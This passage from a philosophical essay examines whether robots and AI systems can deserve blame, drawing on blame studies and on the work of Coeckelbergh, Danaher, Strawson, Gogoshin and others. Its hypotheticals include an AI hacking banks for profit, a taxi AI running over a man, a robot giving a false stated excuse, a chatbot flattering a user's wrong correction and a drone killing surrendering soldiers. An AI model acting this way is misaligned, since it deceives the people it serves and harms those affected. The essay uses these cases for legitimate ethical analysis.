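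Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. A human who obeyed an order to hack the banks received an average blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed the same order. Participants may have thought that the human was freer to refuse. But the difference does not depend only on who was following orders, because a human who was asked only to make money, and who thought of the hacking without help, also received more blame than an AI that did the same (94 against 74).

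This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that people apply the same standards to humans and robots. One possible reason is that a self-driving car has a recognised job and can fail at it as a driver can, whereas people may think of bank robbery as a human crime. But people do not always blame cars and drivers equally. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports a survey of almost 5,000 people, who blamed the human more for accidents in which a human and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes. Meier and colleagues found that breaking a norm increased blame equally for humans and robots, but people could still blame humans more overall.

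### What a blame rating measures

When people rate how much blame a robot deserves on a scale from 1 to 7, only the lowest rating denies all blame, and the other six assign some. The question also suggests that it is sensible to blame a robot. These ratings are therefore better for comparing one robot with another than for showing that people would blame a robot unprompted. Averages can also mislead, because participants who rejected the idea of blaming a robot often set Malle and Scheutz's slider to zero, which lowered the average. An average of 30 could come from a group that mildly blames the robot, or from one in which some people blame it heavily and others not at all.

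The people who played with Robovie provide better evidence on this point because most of them argued with the robot before anyone asked them to rate anything, according to the University of Washington. But an accusation made during an argument may not be a settled judgement, and the 65 percent figure comes from the interviews rather than from these arguments.

The players had also suffered the loss themselves, whereas people who read about Jarvis lost nothing and had never seen the robot. Meeting a robot could increase blame, because it talks back and the harm is personal. It could also reduce blame, because a slow reply or a clumsy turn reminds people that they are dealing with a machine. Readers of a story experience none of this, and they are often told things that a witness would have to guess, such as whether Jarvis was aware of the risk.

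It is also unclear what people mean by "blame". One of Robovie's players said that "the mistake falls to him, and in that sense he's responsible", which may mean only that the robot made the error and the player did not. In Dawtry and Callan's study of the military robot, participants rated moral responsibility and blameworthiness separately. The two ratings were closely correlated for the officer and the operator (0.79 and 0.80) but much less so for the robot (0.44). Some participants apparently thought that a robot could be morally responsible for a death without being blameworthy, or the reverse, a distinction they rarely made for humans.

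Carro and Lagnado's figures suggest that people can also separate blame from causation. When the AI hacked the banks on the user's orders, participants rated it 15 points higher as a cause than for blame. When it chose the hacking itself, the gap was about six points. If "blame" had meant only "cause" to them, the gap should have been the same in both versions. They seem to have blamed the AI less when it was following orders, much as people do with a human who had little choice.

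## The argument that appearing to be an agent is enough

People who blame a robot judge it by what it says and does, or by what they learn about it from a story. Coeckelbergh argues that people judge one another in much the same way, and that the way a robot appears to people could therefore make it a fitting target of some kind of blame. If he is right, people could be justified in blaming a robot that has no mind.

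### From other minds to virtual responsibility

Suppose a man arrives at a hotel late at night and finds that the receptionist has given his room to someone else. She says that a couple turned up with a baby, and that she is sorry. He blames her, although he has known her for two minutes and has only her words and manner to go on. Now suppose that a robot does her job, makes the same decision and gives the same explanation in the same tone. Coeckelbergh's argument would apply to it as follows:

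1. Nobody can observe another being's mental states, so nobody can check directly whether it chose freely or knew what it was doing.
2. People blame one another anyway, on the basis of how others appear to them.
3. This practice is acceptable, and people can do it well or badly.
4. A robot could appear to be a moral agent, as a human does.
5. People would then be justified in holding the robot responsible, in proportion to how far it appears to be a moral agent.

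The argument starts from the problem of other minds, the question of what justifies our belief that other people are conscious. If we had to prove that someone was conscious before blaming them, we could never blame anyone.

Coeckelbergh's main example of how people judge responsibility without proof is a criminal court. The court cannot observe the defendant's free will, so it reconstructs the crime and the history between the criminal and the victim, and tries to imagine what each of them was thinking. In his view, courts claim to find out what really happened in someone's mind but "can only reach appearance". Some reconstructions are still better than others, so he thinks virtual responsibility can both describe how people judge and set a standard for judging well.

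Coeckelbergh also calls the responsibility that humans ascribe to one another "virtual", although the word suggests an imitation that we would accept only for machines. He says that virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame, whether the target is "a human, a dog or a robot". Few people would accept this about humans. The hotel guest who complains to the manager about the receptionist is really blaming her. The argument is more plausible if it claims only that a robot could deserve whatever blame appearances can justify, which leaves open how much blame that is.

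Coeckelbergh did not think any robot of his day met the condition. He expected some robots to appear to act on mental states, which he calls virtual agency. He doubted that anyone would soon build one that met the more demanding standard of appearing to choose freely, apply moral principles and imagine another person's situation. Until someone did, he wrote, "we should blame the users and the designers", who would have to show that they were not responsible. He may have underestimated how readily some people see a robot as a moral agent, since many of Robovie's players held it accountable even though it had only a script and a hidden operator.

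### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that a robot's performance can give it moral status. According to his theory, ethical behaviourism, if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that people agree has moral status, they should grant the robot the same status. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face. Sarah Porter, founder of the World AI Summit, joked that she was putting her smartphone in a dress, calling it Isobel and teaching it to walk. Her joke relies on the assumption that a performance cannot give a machine moral status. Danaher rejects that assumption, but he does not claim that Sophia passes his test.

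Ethical behaviourism, which Danaher defends, is a theory about evidence. He accepts that consciousness may ultimately give a being moral status, but argues that behaviour is enough evidence of that status because we can find out who is conscious only from behaviour. On his view, if a dog's yelps convince us that we have duties towards it, and a robot yelps in the same circumstances, we must either accept similar duties towards the robot or stop treating yelps as evidence. Coeckelbergh departs further from the ordinary view, because he sets aside the question of whether the robot is what it appears to be.

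Danaher developed the theory to explain what humans owe to robots, so it needs a further step to justify blaming them. A robot that behaved like a mouse might be owed kindness, but we don't blame mice for stealing food. Blaming a robot would be justified only if it behaved like a competent adult in the ways that show control and understanding. It might, for example, keep a promise when breaking it would be easier, or recognise when someone else has a good excuse. Danaher mentions duties as well as rights in his principle, so he could take this step, but he does not do so in his article.

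Danaher thinks that when we are unsure whether a being has moral status, we should lean towards including it, because excluding a being that deserves concern is worse than including one that doesn't. This argument would not work for blame, where caution usually favours the accused, and a court that is unsure of a defendant's guilt acquits. Danaher also quotes two disability-rights scholars, Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn, who would treat any sign of purpose as evidence of intention. But they want to protect disabled people's decisions, which gives no reason to be equally quick to find fault.

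### Accountable without being responsible

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) avoid the problem of other minds by defining moral agency so that it does not require a mind. On their definition, an agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. It is a moral agent if it can also do good or evil. A hospital computer that adjusts patients' treatment and revises its own procedures could therefore be a moral agent, because its actions can cure or kill.

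Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer takes into account. Menace, a machine designed by the computer scientist Donald Michie around 1960, plays noughts and crosses using about 300 matchboxes, one for each position. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves, and the operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made, and if it wins, the operator adds more of them. Menace is an agent at the level of someone who sees only the games, and so sees a player that learns, but not at the level of someone who also sees the boxes and can tell that a fixed rule governs the beads.

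Because Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility, their account offers little support for blame. Himma (2007), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, treats accountability and moral responsibility as the same thing, and as part of what "moral agent" means. The disagreement is partly about words. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a weaker sense borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of responsibility do not arise. Coeckelbergh objects that people who see something as a moral agent ordinarily also hold it responsible, so separating the two ideas departs from the practice he wants to justify.

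The weaker sense is still useful because it lets an investigator identify the hospital computer as the source of a death and disconnect it without first deciding whether it has a mind. But it does not show who is to blame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether a system that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Learning alone does not seem to remove the designer's responsibility. In the case of Menace, Michie chose the rule for changing the beads, even though he did not choose the machine's moves in the hundredth game.

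### When the receptionist turns out to be an actor

Suppose the receptionist is an actor in a hidden-camera programme, and nobody has taken the guest's room. When the camera crew comes out, the guest stops blaming her for giving it away, though he may now blame her for the prank. Her performance was as convincing as before, but he had treated it as evidence that she had decided to give the room away, and he now knows that she hadn't. Coeckelbergh compares moral life to the theatre, where we do not ask whether an actor really has the character's desires. But in the theatre we already know that the actor is performing, which is why we don't ask.

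Coeckelbergh could reply that the camera crew was also an appearance, so the guest corrected a narrower view with a fuller one without looking into the actor's mind. Danaher makes a similar point about a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see him jumping up and down the next day, you have reason to think he was pretending. This reply is good because it explains how people who go by appearances can discover that they were wrong. But it also means that blame should depend on everything we can observe, including how the behaviour came about, so the guest would be wrong to ignore the camera crew because the apology had been so moving.

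Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that we treat behaviour as evidence and infer whatever best explains it. When a dog yelps after someone kicks it, the best explanation is pain. He thinks we come to believe in other people's minds in the same way, since each of us knows from experience what pain is and how it makes us behave. If he is right, the guest infers from the receptionist's words that the receptionist made a decision, and assigns blame on that basis. Coeckelbergh's account leaves out this inference. With humans it is so safe that we rarely notice making it, and Smids agrees that human behaviour is enough to establish human moral status, but it does not follow that the inference is equally safe with a robot.

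We also need some idea of what we are looking for before we can tell which appearances matter. Danaher says that a robot would not have to sweat or scratch its nose to have moral status. Smids replies that Danaher can exclude sweating only by assuming that some other property, such as the capacity for complex thought, gives a being its status. The same is true of blame. The receptionist's uniform has no bearing on her guilt, but it matters whether she seemed to know that the room was taken, because knowledge is one of the ordinary conditions of responsibility. Coeckelbergh wants to judge by the appearance of such conditions instead of their reality, but he still needs them to decide which appearances count.

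### Apologies that someone designed

The robot receptionist's apology has at least two possible explanations. The robot may regret what it did, or its manufacturer may have made it apologise because apologies calm people down. Smids considers a robot dog that screams when kicked, and finds it far more plausible that its designers made it imitate pain than that it feels any. He says that nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and that the feeling would add nothing to its outward performance.

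An apology is evidence of regret only if it is more likely when there is regret than when there isn't. If a rule makes the robot say sorry after every mistake, it will say sorry whether or not it regrets anything, so the apology shouldn't change how confident the guest is that the robot feels regret. Robovie's apology was of this kind, because it was scripted.

Danaher replies to a similar objection from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller by arguing that being designed does not rule out moral status. If parents used genetic engineering to choose some of their child's traits, the child would still have the same status as any other. Smids can accept this, because he claims only that a thing's design may provide another explanation for its behaviour, not that a designed thing cannot have a mind. Hotels also train human receptionists to apologise, and a guest who knows this will take the apology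 less seriously. But the guest has plenty of other reasons to believe that a human receptionist can feel regret.

A better reply is that some things are hard to imitate without doing them. A robot can imitate pain without feeling any, but a machine that imitates a noughts-and-crosses player well enough is playing noughts and crosses. Suppose the robot receptionist seems to weigh the guests' needs because its designers built it to compare those needs and act on the result. Its design explains its behaviour but doesn't show that the comparison was fake. Even Smids allows that it might be very hard to build a machine that behaves exactly as if it were self-aware but isn't. Knowing that a robot was designed is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that it feels regret than to doubt that it makes choices. How far the robot can be blamed then depends on whether a being that feels nothing can be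 at fault.

Product design raises another problem for the claim that blame should be proportional to appearance. Suppose the hotel runs the same software on a plain touchscreen, which gives the room away for the same reason and displays only "Room unavailable". The touchscreen looks less like a moral agent than the robot, so it would deserve less blame for the same decision. A manufacturer could then increase or reduce its product's share of blame by changing the voice. Coeckelbergh might answer that people should judge the whole performance rather than the voice alone. But the performance also includes giving reasons and apologising, and a manufacturer can add both without changing how the software allocates rooms.

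### Looking inside the machine

The guest cannot look inside the receptionist's head, but an engineer can read the robot's program, check its records and rerun the evening with different guests. Suppose the records show that the robot gives a room to whoever checks in first, and that it picked its remark about the baby from a list of excuses guests tend to accept. The engineer can then establish, without solving the problem of other minds, that the robot did not give the room away for the reason it stated.

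Danaher could include this evidence. He defines behaviour broadly enough to cover any observable pattern, including brain activity, so he could also count activity in a computer. Coeckelbergh could call the records another appearance. But they would then concede most of what Smids wants, which is that all the evidence should count. A robot could appear responsible to people who meet it in the lobby, then stop appearing so when its records are examined in the workshop.

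Their best response is that looking inside a robot often settles less than we expect. Danaher points out that neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people what they feel, so even brain scans have to be interpreted using behaviour. He also imagines someone who learns that their spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. It would be cruel to stop treating the spouse as a person merely because of what they are made of. But the discovery doesn't explain why the spouse was loving. If doctors had also found that the spouse's affection came only from a list of phrases that humans find reassuring, the marriage would look very different. An inspection can therefore undermine an attribution by revealing a particular cause, such as the robot's list of excuses, but not merely by revealing a mechanism, because human behaviour has mechanisms too.

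### Whether current chatbots meet the condition

The chatbots of 2025 and 2026 do much of what Coeckelbergh thought unlikely. Without scripted answers, they can explain why a family with a baby should have the last room, describe how the other guest might feel, admit a mistake and apologise. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor defined a full ethical agent as one that makes explicit ethical judgements and is generally "competent to reasonably justify them". Current chatbots often fit this description if we judge them only by their answers.

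It is less clear that AI systems appear to people as moral agents. Participants in Ladak and colleagues' survey rated ChatGPT far below an adult human for moral agency, while Carro and Lagnado's participants readily blamed an AI that chose to hack bank accounts. However, both groups were judging from short descriptions. Coeckelbergh's condition concerns how a machine appears to the people who deal with it, so better evidence would come from people who had just argued with a chatbot about something it had done.

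Meeting Danaher's demand for consistency takes more than a single good conversation. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that its correct sum is wrong, and it apologises. The user then says that the sum was right after all, and it apologises again. In a person, this would suggest a wish to please rather than regret. If the chatbot promises to check its sums in future but keeps no memory of the conversation, it cannot deliberately keep the promise. Chatbots differ in these respects, so one might meet the demand while another fails.

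Philosophers also disagree about what good performance would show. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that an AI system could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough, and the other that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) belongs to the first camp. It treats responsibility as a spectrum, on which a thermostat has none and a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, is a partial moral agent. It argues that such a model makes reasoned decisions, which the second camp denies.

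Keshet (2026) argues for the second camp in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He holds that responsible agents must be able to regard their actions as their own and answer for them. A language model produces text by repeatedly calculating the probability of each possible next word or fragment and selecting one, often partly at random. He says that randomness is not choice, and that a model which generates several lines of reasoning and picks the most common conclusion has not weighed any reasons.

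Keshet is right about randomness, since Menace's random beads do not make it free. But his description of the mechanism does not settle whether a model has reasons or commitments, because a description of nerve cells firing would not mention them either, and people have both. He also says that models learn by predicting the next word of existing text and do not sample during training. This fits the first stage of training, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and the training process rewards the better ones. Keshet's account therefore leaves out part of how current models come to behave as they do, though this does not show that they have commitments.

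If a chatbot met Coeckelbergh's condition, people would be justified in holding it virtually responsible. This would not excuse the company that made it, because Coeckelbergh also asks whether a machine appears to share responsibility with others, and the company would usually appear responsible too. It also would not make the chatbot a moral agent in the ordinary sense. Gogoshin (2021) observes in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that Coeckelbergh and Danaher show at most that robots can be fitting targets of some of our practices, which does not make them morally responsible.

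Chatbots also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including what people write when they are sorry. We should therefore expect them to produce convincing apologies whether or not they regret anything, so their apologies are weak evidence of regret. Children also learn to say sorry by copying adults, often before they understand what it means, but parents do not rely on the word alone. They look at whether the child stops hitting her brother and whether, in a later quarrel about something else, she can explain why hitting him was wrong.

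## The argument from how people hold one another responsible

Parents who teach a small child to say sorry for hitting someone do not usually resent the child as they would resent an adult who did the same. The philosopher P. F. Strawson made this difference central to his theory of responsibility in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). On his theory, the question about a robot is whether we should respond to it as we would to the adult or to the child.

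### Resentment and the objective attitude

Strawson was responding to a dispute about free will. Some philosophers held that nobody deserves blame if earlier causes determine everything people do, while others defended blame because it improves behaviour. He thought both sides neglected what it is like to deal with other people. We resent people who treat us badly and are grateful to those who go out of their way to help us. Strawson called such feelings reactive attitudes, and included forgiveness, guilt and indignation on behalf of others. They respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that a person's behaviour shows. On his account, holding someone responsible largely consists in being prone to these attitudes towards them and expecting basic regard from them. He doubted that people could stop holding one another responsible if they became convinced of determinism, and saw no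 reason why they should.

Suppose Ruth, who is 82, needs help to leave her flat. On Monday her care robot promises to take her down to the garden at three the next day to meet an old friend. At three on Tuesday the robot is folding laundry. The friend waits an hour and goes home.

If the lift had broken down, Ruth would have no reason to resent the robot. A human carer would have the same excuse, because a broken lift shows nothing about the carer's attitude to Ruth. Strawson contrasts excusing someone with exempting them from resentment altogether, as we do with a small child or a person with a severe mental illness. We then take what he calls the objective attitude and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train, though we may still fear or pity them. People sometimes take this attitude towards a normal adult too, such as to get through a day with an impossible colleague. So Ruth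 can decide to see the robot as a thing that needs adjusting, but this doesn't show that it is nothing more.

If the lift was working, and the robot's records show that it still had the promise in memory but ranked finishing the laundry above it, then the robot has no excuse, though it may still be exempt. Most of Robovie's players argued with it as though it were responsible, but one exempted it, saying that you can't get mad at it because it is like a baby.

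One might also doubt that the robot promised anything. A promise gives Ruth a claim against whoever made it, so if a robot cannot owe anyone anything, the care company made the promise. But this objection assumes that a robot cannot owe anything, which is part of what is in dispute.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argues that a machine might be responsible in one way and not in another. The argument uses the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility. As Gogoshin summarises them, attributability depends on an agent's character, answerability on its judgements about what is worth doing, and accountability on its regard for others.

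Attributability is the easiest for a robot to meet. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. Each comes across a man lying in a narrow lane at night, works out that stopping would take time and that nobody would find out, and runs him over. Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to what is right. Altehenger and her co-authors argue that Tesber is literally indifferent too. They argue that AI systems can have desires on three of the four theories of desire they consider, and possibly on the fourth. According to the reward theory, for example, wanting something means having a learning system that treats it as a reward. If Tesber learns this way, its system strengthens whatever brought in profit, but doesn't treat doing what is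 right as a reward.

If Ruth's robot learned from a signal that rewarded finished chores but not kept promises, then on this account its behaviour shows a lack of good will. Ruth would be right to think that it puts chores before her. But this standard is low, since a vacuum cleaner that learns from similar signals and sucks up a wedding ring would seem to meet it too. Altehenger and colleagues also say that this kind of blame consists of a negative judgement and disapproval, without resentment, so Ruth could blame the robot in this sense while taking the objective attitude towards it.

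Answerability requires more, because Ruth must be able to ask the robot why it stayed with the laundry and challenge its answer. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, thought that no current system could take part in such an exchange, and said that even ChatGPT could not explain or justify how it reached its decisions. But a care robot running on a current language model can now give a reason in conversation, reply to "but you promised", and concede that the laundry could have waited.

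The reason a robot gives may not be the true one. Champagne points out in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* that the part of a robot that produces explanations need not be the part that produced the behaviour. Ruth's robot might say that it let her rest because she looked tired, although its records show only that it ranked laundry higher. Engineers could check by rerunning the afternoon with Ruth looking wide awake. If the robot still folds laundry, her apparent tiredness was not its reason. People also invent reasons after the fact, so we shouldn't demand perfect accuracy from a robot. But if its explanations regularly failed such tests, it could not really answer for what it did. Passing them would give it a much better claim to be answerable.

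Accountability is the kind of responsibility closest to Strawson's resentment, and the hardest for a robot to meet. Ruth would have to be right that the robot could have regard for her, and not just an accurate idea of what keeps her satisfied. In a later reply to Champagne, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) says that AI is not close enough to us in kind for the same sorts of responsibility, but argues that our attitudes and practices can adapt to it.

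### Whether practice comes first

Champagne's main objection is that no change in our practices can make a robot responsible. In one example, officials in China arrest a tourist for spying and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. The tourist doesn't know. State television broadcasts the story and a billion people blame him, but their blame cannot give him the knowledge. Champagne concludes that being held responsible is different from being responsible, and that robots lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy.

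Someone who thinks that responsibility depends on our practices can accept that a crowd can be wrong about a particular case, as the example shows. Football's rules exist only because people made them, yet a whole stadium can be wrong about whether a player was offside. Similarly, our practices might determine what it takes to be responsible without making every accusation true.

Champagne also describes a woman who worked as a hospital nurse in Quebec for 20 years before officials found that the age on her licence number did not match her own. A search found no evidence of a nursing degree. People were troubled although nobody could point to bad work, which suggests they care about more than performance. But she lacked a qualification, and qualifications exist only because institutions award them. The case is therefore evidence against judging by performance alone, which Coeckelbergh's virtual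 responsibility might seem to allow, but not against a standard that comes from social practice.

Tigard's view has a different weakness. If we can adapt our practices to robots, we could presumably also adapt them to lifts and start resenting lifts that break down. He needs some reason to think that holding robots responsible would be a sensible extension of what we already do.

### Robots that keep the rules

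Gogoshin offers such a reason by looking at what our practices do. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend finds out why and resents him. The resentment stings, which gives the man a reason to keep his word next time. That reason is separate from what makes keeping a promise right, since breaking it would have been wrong even if nobody had resented it. We also seldom ask people why they kept a promise, so someone who wants to look good gets the same approval as someone who cares. Gogoshin concludes that our practices shape and reflect the ability to follow moral norms reliably, whatever the motive. A robot with this ability would be morally responsible by the standard we apply to one another.

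Gogoshin does not think that a robot needs to feel hurt by blame, because its designers can make it follow the rules in other ways. She also does not think that being built to behave well rules out responsibility, and cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who argues that a person incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for acting well. In 2021 Gogoshin left it to others to decide whether machines could learn moral norms. Language models have since learned from text how to apply a wide range of them in conversation, though applying a norm in an answer is easier than following it all day in someone's home.

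On this account, Ruth's robot is responsible for breaking a promise if it has kept its last 300, but probably isn't responsible for breaking any if it breaks half of them. Gogoshin accepts a similar result for people, and says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the relevant ability. This is hard to believe of a swindler who has never kept a promise. He understands promises well enough to exploit them, and his victims are surely right to resent him.

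The story about the match also counts against her view. The friend becomes resentful on learning that the man's motive was selfish. If the man had stayed at the bar because another customer had collapsed, the friend would have had no reason to resent him, even though he would have broken the same promise. People cannot observe motives directly, so their resentment depends on the motives they infer. This is much closer to Strawson's view than to a standard of reliable behaviour.

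Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilt and that people therefore cannot forgive them in the ordinary way. She answers that a robot can be responsible even if actively blaming it is never appropriate. She proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that take responsibility for those who cannot and give the people wronged somewhere to turn. For Ruth, this might mean a care service that has to apologise and arrange another visit. That would be useful, but the service could do the same after a lift broke down. Ruth's robot would be called responsible but would not be a target of the resentment Strawson had in mind.

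### Conditions drawn from companies

The philosopher Christian List proposed a different standard in 2021, based on what makes companies responsible. In Gogoshin's summary, a responsible entity must be able to judge its options morally and respond correctly to those judgements, get the information it needs to do so, and control which option it takes. A company can meet the first condition through an ethics committee, for example. List sees no reason why an AI system could not meet all three. Altehenger and Menges quote him as saying that electronic hardware is not "an in-principle barrier".

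Ruth's robot knew about the promise and could have gone to the garden. The requirement of moral judgement is harder to meet. A robot with a current language model will readily say, if asked in the abstract, that a carer should keep such a promise. But if a separate scheduling program ranked the laundry first without ever using this judgement, the robot would be like a company that never consults its ethics committee. It would not meet List's requirement that the judgement affect what the system does. The manufacturer could fix this by having the robot check its plans against its own moral assessment before acting. List allowed that the systems existing when he wrote might not meet his conditions. Better performance could answer this objection, and current systems already go some way towards doing so.

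List thinks an AI system could be responsible without being conscious. In his view, a being needs consciousness to matter morally for its own sake, so people might not owe a responsible robot the protections they owe one another. He suggests that AI systems could be backed by assets or insurance to compensate their victims. Altehenger and Menges observe that this leaves out blame, which is a large part of how people hold one another responsible. An insurer could pay Ruth for her lost afternoon without anyone recognising that she had been let down.

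### Whether a responsible being needs feelings

The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi reads Strawson in a way that would exempt Ruth's robot even if it met List's conditions. On her reading, being responsible requires the capacities that members of the moral community ordinarily have. People can ordinarily feel resentment and guilt, understand another person's resentment as a demand for better treatment, and respond to that demand.

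On this reading, a machine must meet two conditions to be responsible. People must be disposed to take reactive attitudes towards it, and it must really have the ordinary capacities, including emotions. Weak AI, which here means a system that behaves like a person but has no inner life, fails the second condition. Making weak AI more common would not change this, just as a baby boom would not make babies responsible. If Ruth's robot is weak AI and she resents it, she is making the same mistake as someone who resents a table after banging a knee on it. Strong AI, which also has an inner life, could be responsible if it had the right emotions.

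The conclusion about weak AI is nearly true by definition, because if ill will requires an inner life, a machine without one cannot have ill will. The hard part is telling which kind of machine Ruth has. One proposal, borrowed from research on octopuses, is to credit a machine with a humanlike capacity only when nothing else explains its behaviour. Under this rule, a moving apology from a current robot proves little, because training on human apologies explains it. But the rule might also prevent us from ever recognising emotions in a machine that had learned from people, even if it had them.

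People blame companies without supposing that they feel anything, which is a problem for the view that responsibility requires feelings. Courtenage (2023) points out in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that a company that dumps sewage in a river cannot feel people's anger, but can respond when they express it through a boycott. If companies are responsible, then either a responsible being does not need feelings, or a company's human members supply them. The philosopher Stephanie Collins takes the second view. She thinks that responsibility requires awareness of one's own wrongdoing, which a company can have only through its members. Ruth's robot has no members, so on Collins's view the comparison with companies does not show that the robot can be responsible.

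The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests "machine guilt" as a substitute for one of the missing feelings. This is a state that prompts a robot to revise its picture of a situation after a mistake, which is part of what guilt does in people. With such a state, Ruth's robot might stop ranking laundry above promises. That would be enough if Ruth only wanted it to behave better. But if she wanted it to mind having let her down, she would have to believe that the state involved caring about her, which better behaviour would not establish.

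### Whether blaming a robot makes sense

In *Robots to Blame?* (2020), the philosopher Dina Babushkina argues that robots do not meet the rational constraints on blame, or on related responses such as resentment and forgiveness. These constraints are the things that must be true of a target for the response to make sense. For example, one can be pleased about a sunny wedding day, but it makes no sense to be grateful to the weather. According to Gogoshin, Babushkina holds that people cannot meaningfully hold robots to account because robots lack the necessary psychology. If that is right, Ruth can get over what happened, but she cannot forgive the robot, because it has no guilt to forgive.

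Altehenger and Menges think blaming an AI system can still serve a purpose. If Ruth's daughter says angrily that the robot broke its promise, she protests against how it treated her mother, shows that she takes promises seriously, and takes Ruth's side. None of this requires the robot to understand. Altehenger and Menges compare such blame to condemning American slaveholders, who are long dead and cannot answer, and conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other considerations may outweigh it.

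The comparison with slaveholders shows only that blame can be appropriate when its target cannot hear it. Condemning slaveholders is appropriate because they were at fault, so the comparison does not show that we can appropriately blame something that did no wrong. Ruth's daughter could also take her mother's side by blaming the company, or by saying that Ruth deserved better. Altehenger and Menges reply that the real culprit is sometimes out of reach when a victim needs support. This is a fair reason to say something at once, but it is not a reason to think that the robot is at fault.

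Babushkina also holds that blaming robots is morally wrong in itself, which is harder to defend. Blaming the innocent is usually wrong because it treats them unfairly, but Altehenger and Menges argue that this objection does not apply if blame cannot harm the machine. Another worry is scapegoating. If Ruth blames only the robot, perhaps nobody will ask who decided to reward it for finished chores. But she can blame the robot and also complain to the company. The risk of scapegoating is a good reason to be careful about blaming robots, but it does not make every instance wrong.

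### Designed desires

Suppose that Ruth has a human carer, Tom, and that someone secretly implants in him an overwhelming desire to finish the laundry. Nobody forces him to break his promise, and he does what he wants, but most people would excuse him once they knew about the implanted desire. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control. Courtenage argues that every machine is in Tom's position because its designers have determined what it wants and how it chooses, which would mean that Ruth's robot always has an excuse.

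Companies also have designers, but Courtenage thinks companies escape the problem. Board members have values that did not come from the company's founding documents, and they can rewrite those documents. Engineers can rewrite a robot's program too, but they are not part of the robot, so their freedom does not become its own. Adding randomness would not help, since the robot would follow the random result only because it was designed to. Letting the robot rewrite its own program would not help either, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. This is also an objection to List, whose conditions concern how a system works now and not where its desires came from.

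In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä make the related argument that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering. They mean this to apply to all robots, including future ones.

The comparison with Tom is not quite right, however, because the implant overrode an outlook he already had, and the robot had no earlier outlook. A closer comparison would be a woman whose parents secretly planned every lesson of her childhood so that she would put tidiness before people. If she can now think about what they taught her and reject it, many people would blame her for leaving Ruth upstairs. Courtenage could say that she would be rejecting it by standards her parents also gave her. But everyone judges their upbringing by standards that came from somewhere. Unless people have a freedom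 that no upbringing can explain, the argument threatens to excuse them as well as robots. It is therefore much more persuasive to someone who believes in such freedom than to a compatibilist.

Courtenage's account of design is also dated. In 2023 he argued that a design must direct a machine's choices, because otherwise its makers could not be sure that it would achieve their goal. This fits his example of a program that sorts faces. The developers of a large language model choose the training text and what to reward, but they do not specify each of its preferences, and they sometimes get ones they did not want. Courtenage allows that a machine with a sufficiently "weak" design might be responsible, such as a robot told only to make people happy and to learn how. Current models may be closer to this than the systems he had in mind. But a weak design does not by itself give a robot control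 over its desires. If Ruth's robot came to prefer laundry through an accident of training, it did not choose that preference any more than if an engineer had programmed it in.

### What a better robot would change

Suppose the care company replaces Ruth's robot with a better one. The new robot keeps its promises unless it has an excuse Ruth would accept, and the reasons it gives pass the engineers' tests. Once, it forgets to phone her friend, and she tells it off. A month later, it has to choose between cleaning the windows and collecting a letter she is waiting for. It collects the letter, and when she asks why, it mentions the call it forgot to make.

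Ruth could reasonably ask this robot to explain itself and expect it to learn from what she says. Altehenger and Menges's (2024) doubts about conversation would have little force, and the robot would come close to meeting List's conditions. Strawson thought that parents cannot take either attitude purely toward a young child, because the child is only gradually becoming responsible. Ruth might similarly manage the robot in some respects and argue with it in others. But parents who treat a child as slightly more responsible than she is have good reason to expect her to grow into that responsibility, whereas Ruth has no such reason to expect the robot to develop feelings.

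Better behaviour alone would not satisfy those who require emotions, because they already accept that a machine without emotions could behave perfectly. It would not satisfy Courtenage either, and might even strengthen his case. If the new robot keeps its promises because the company has specified its priorities more tightly, then its designers have shaped its desires more fully than they shaped the old robot's.

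## What punishing a robot could achieve

Ruth's new robot behaved better after she scolded it, but scolding is a mild sanction. When a machine kills or maims someone, people may want a real punishment, and it is unclear who it would be fitting to punish.

### Harm without a fitting target

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

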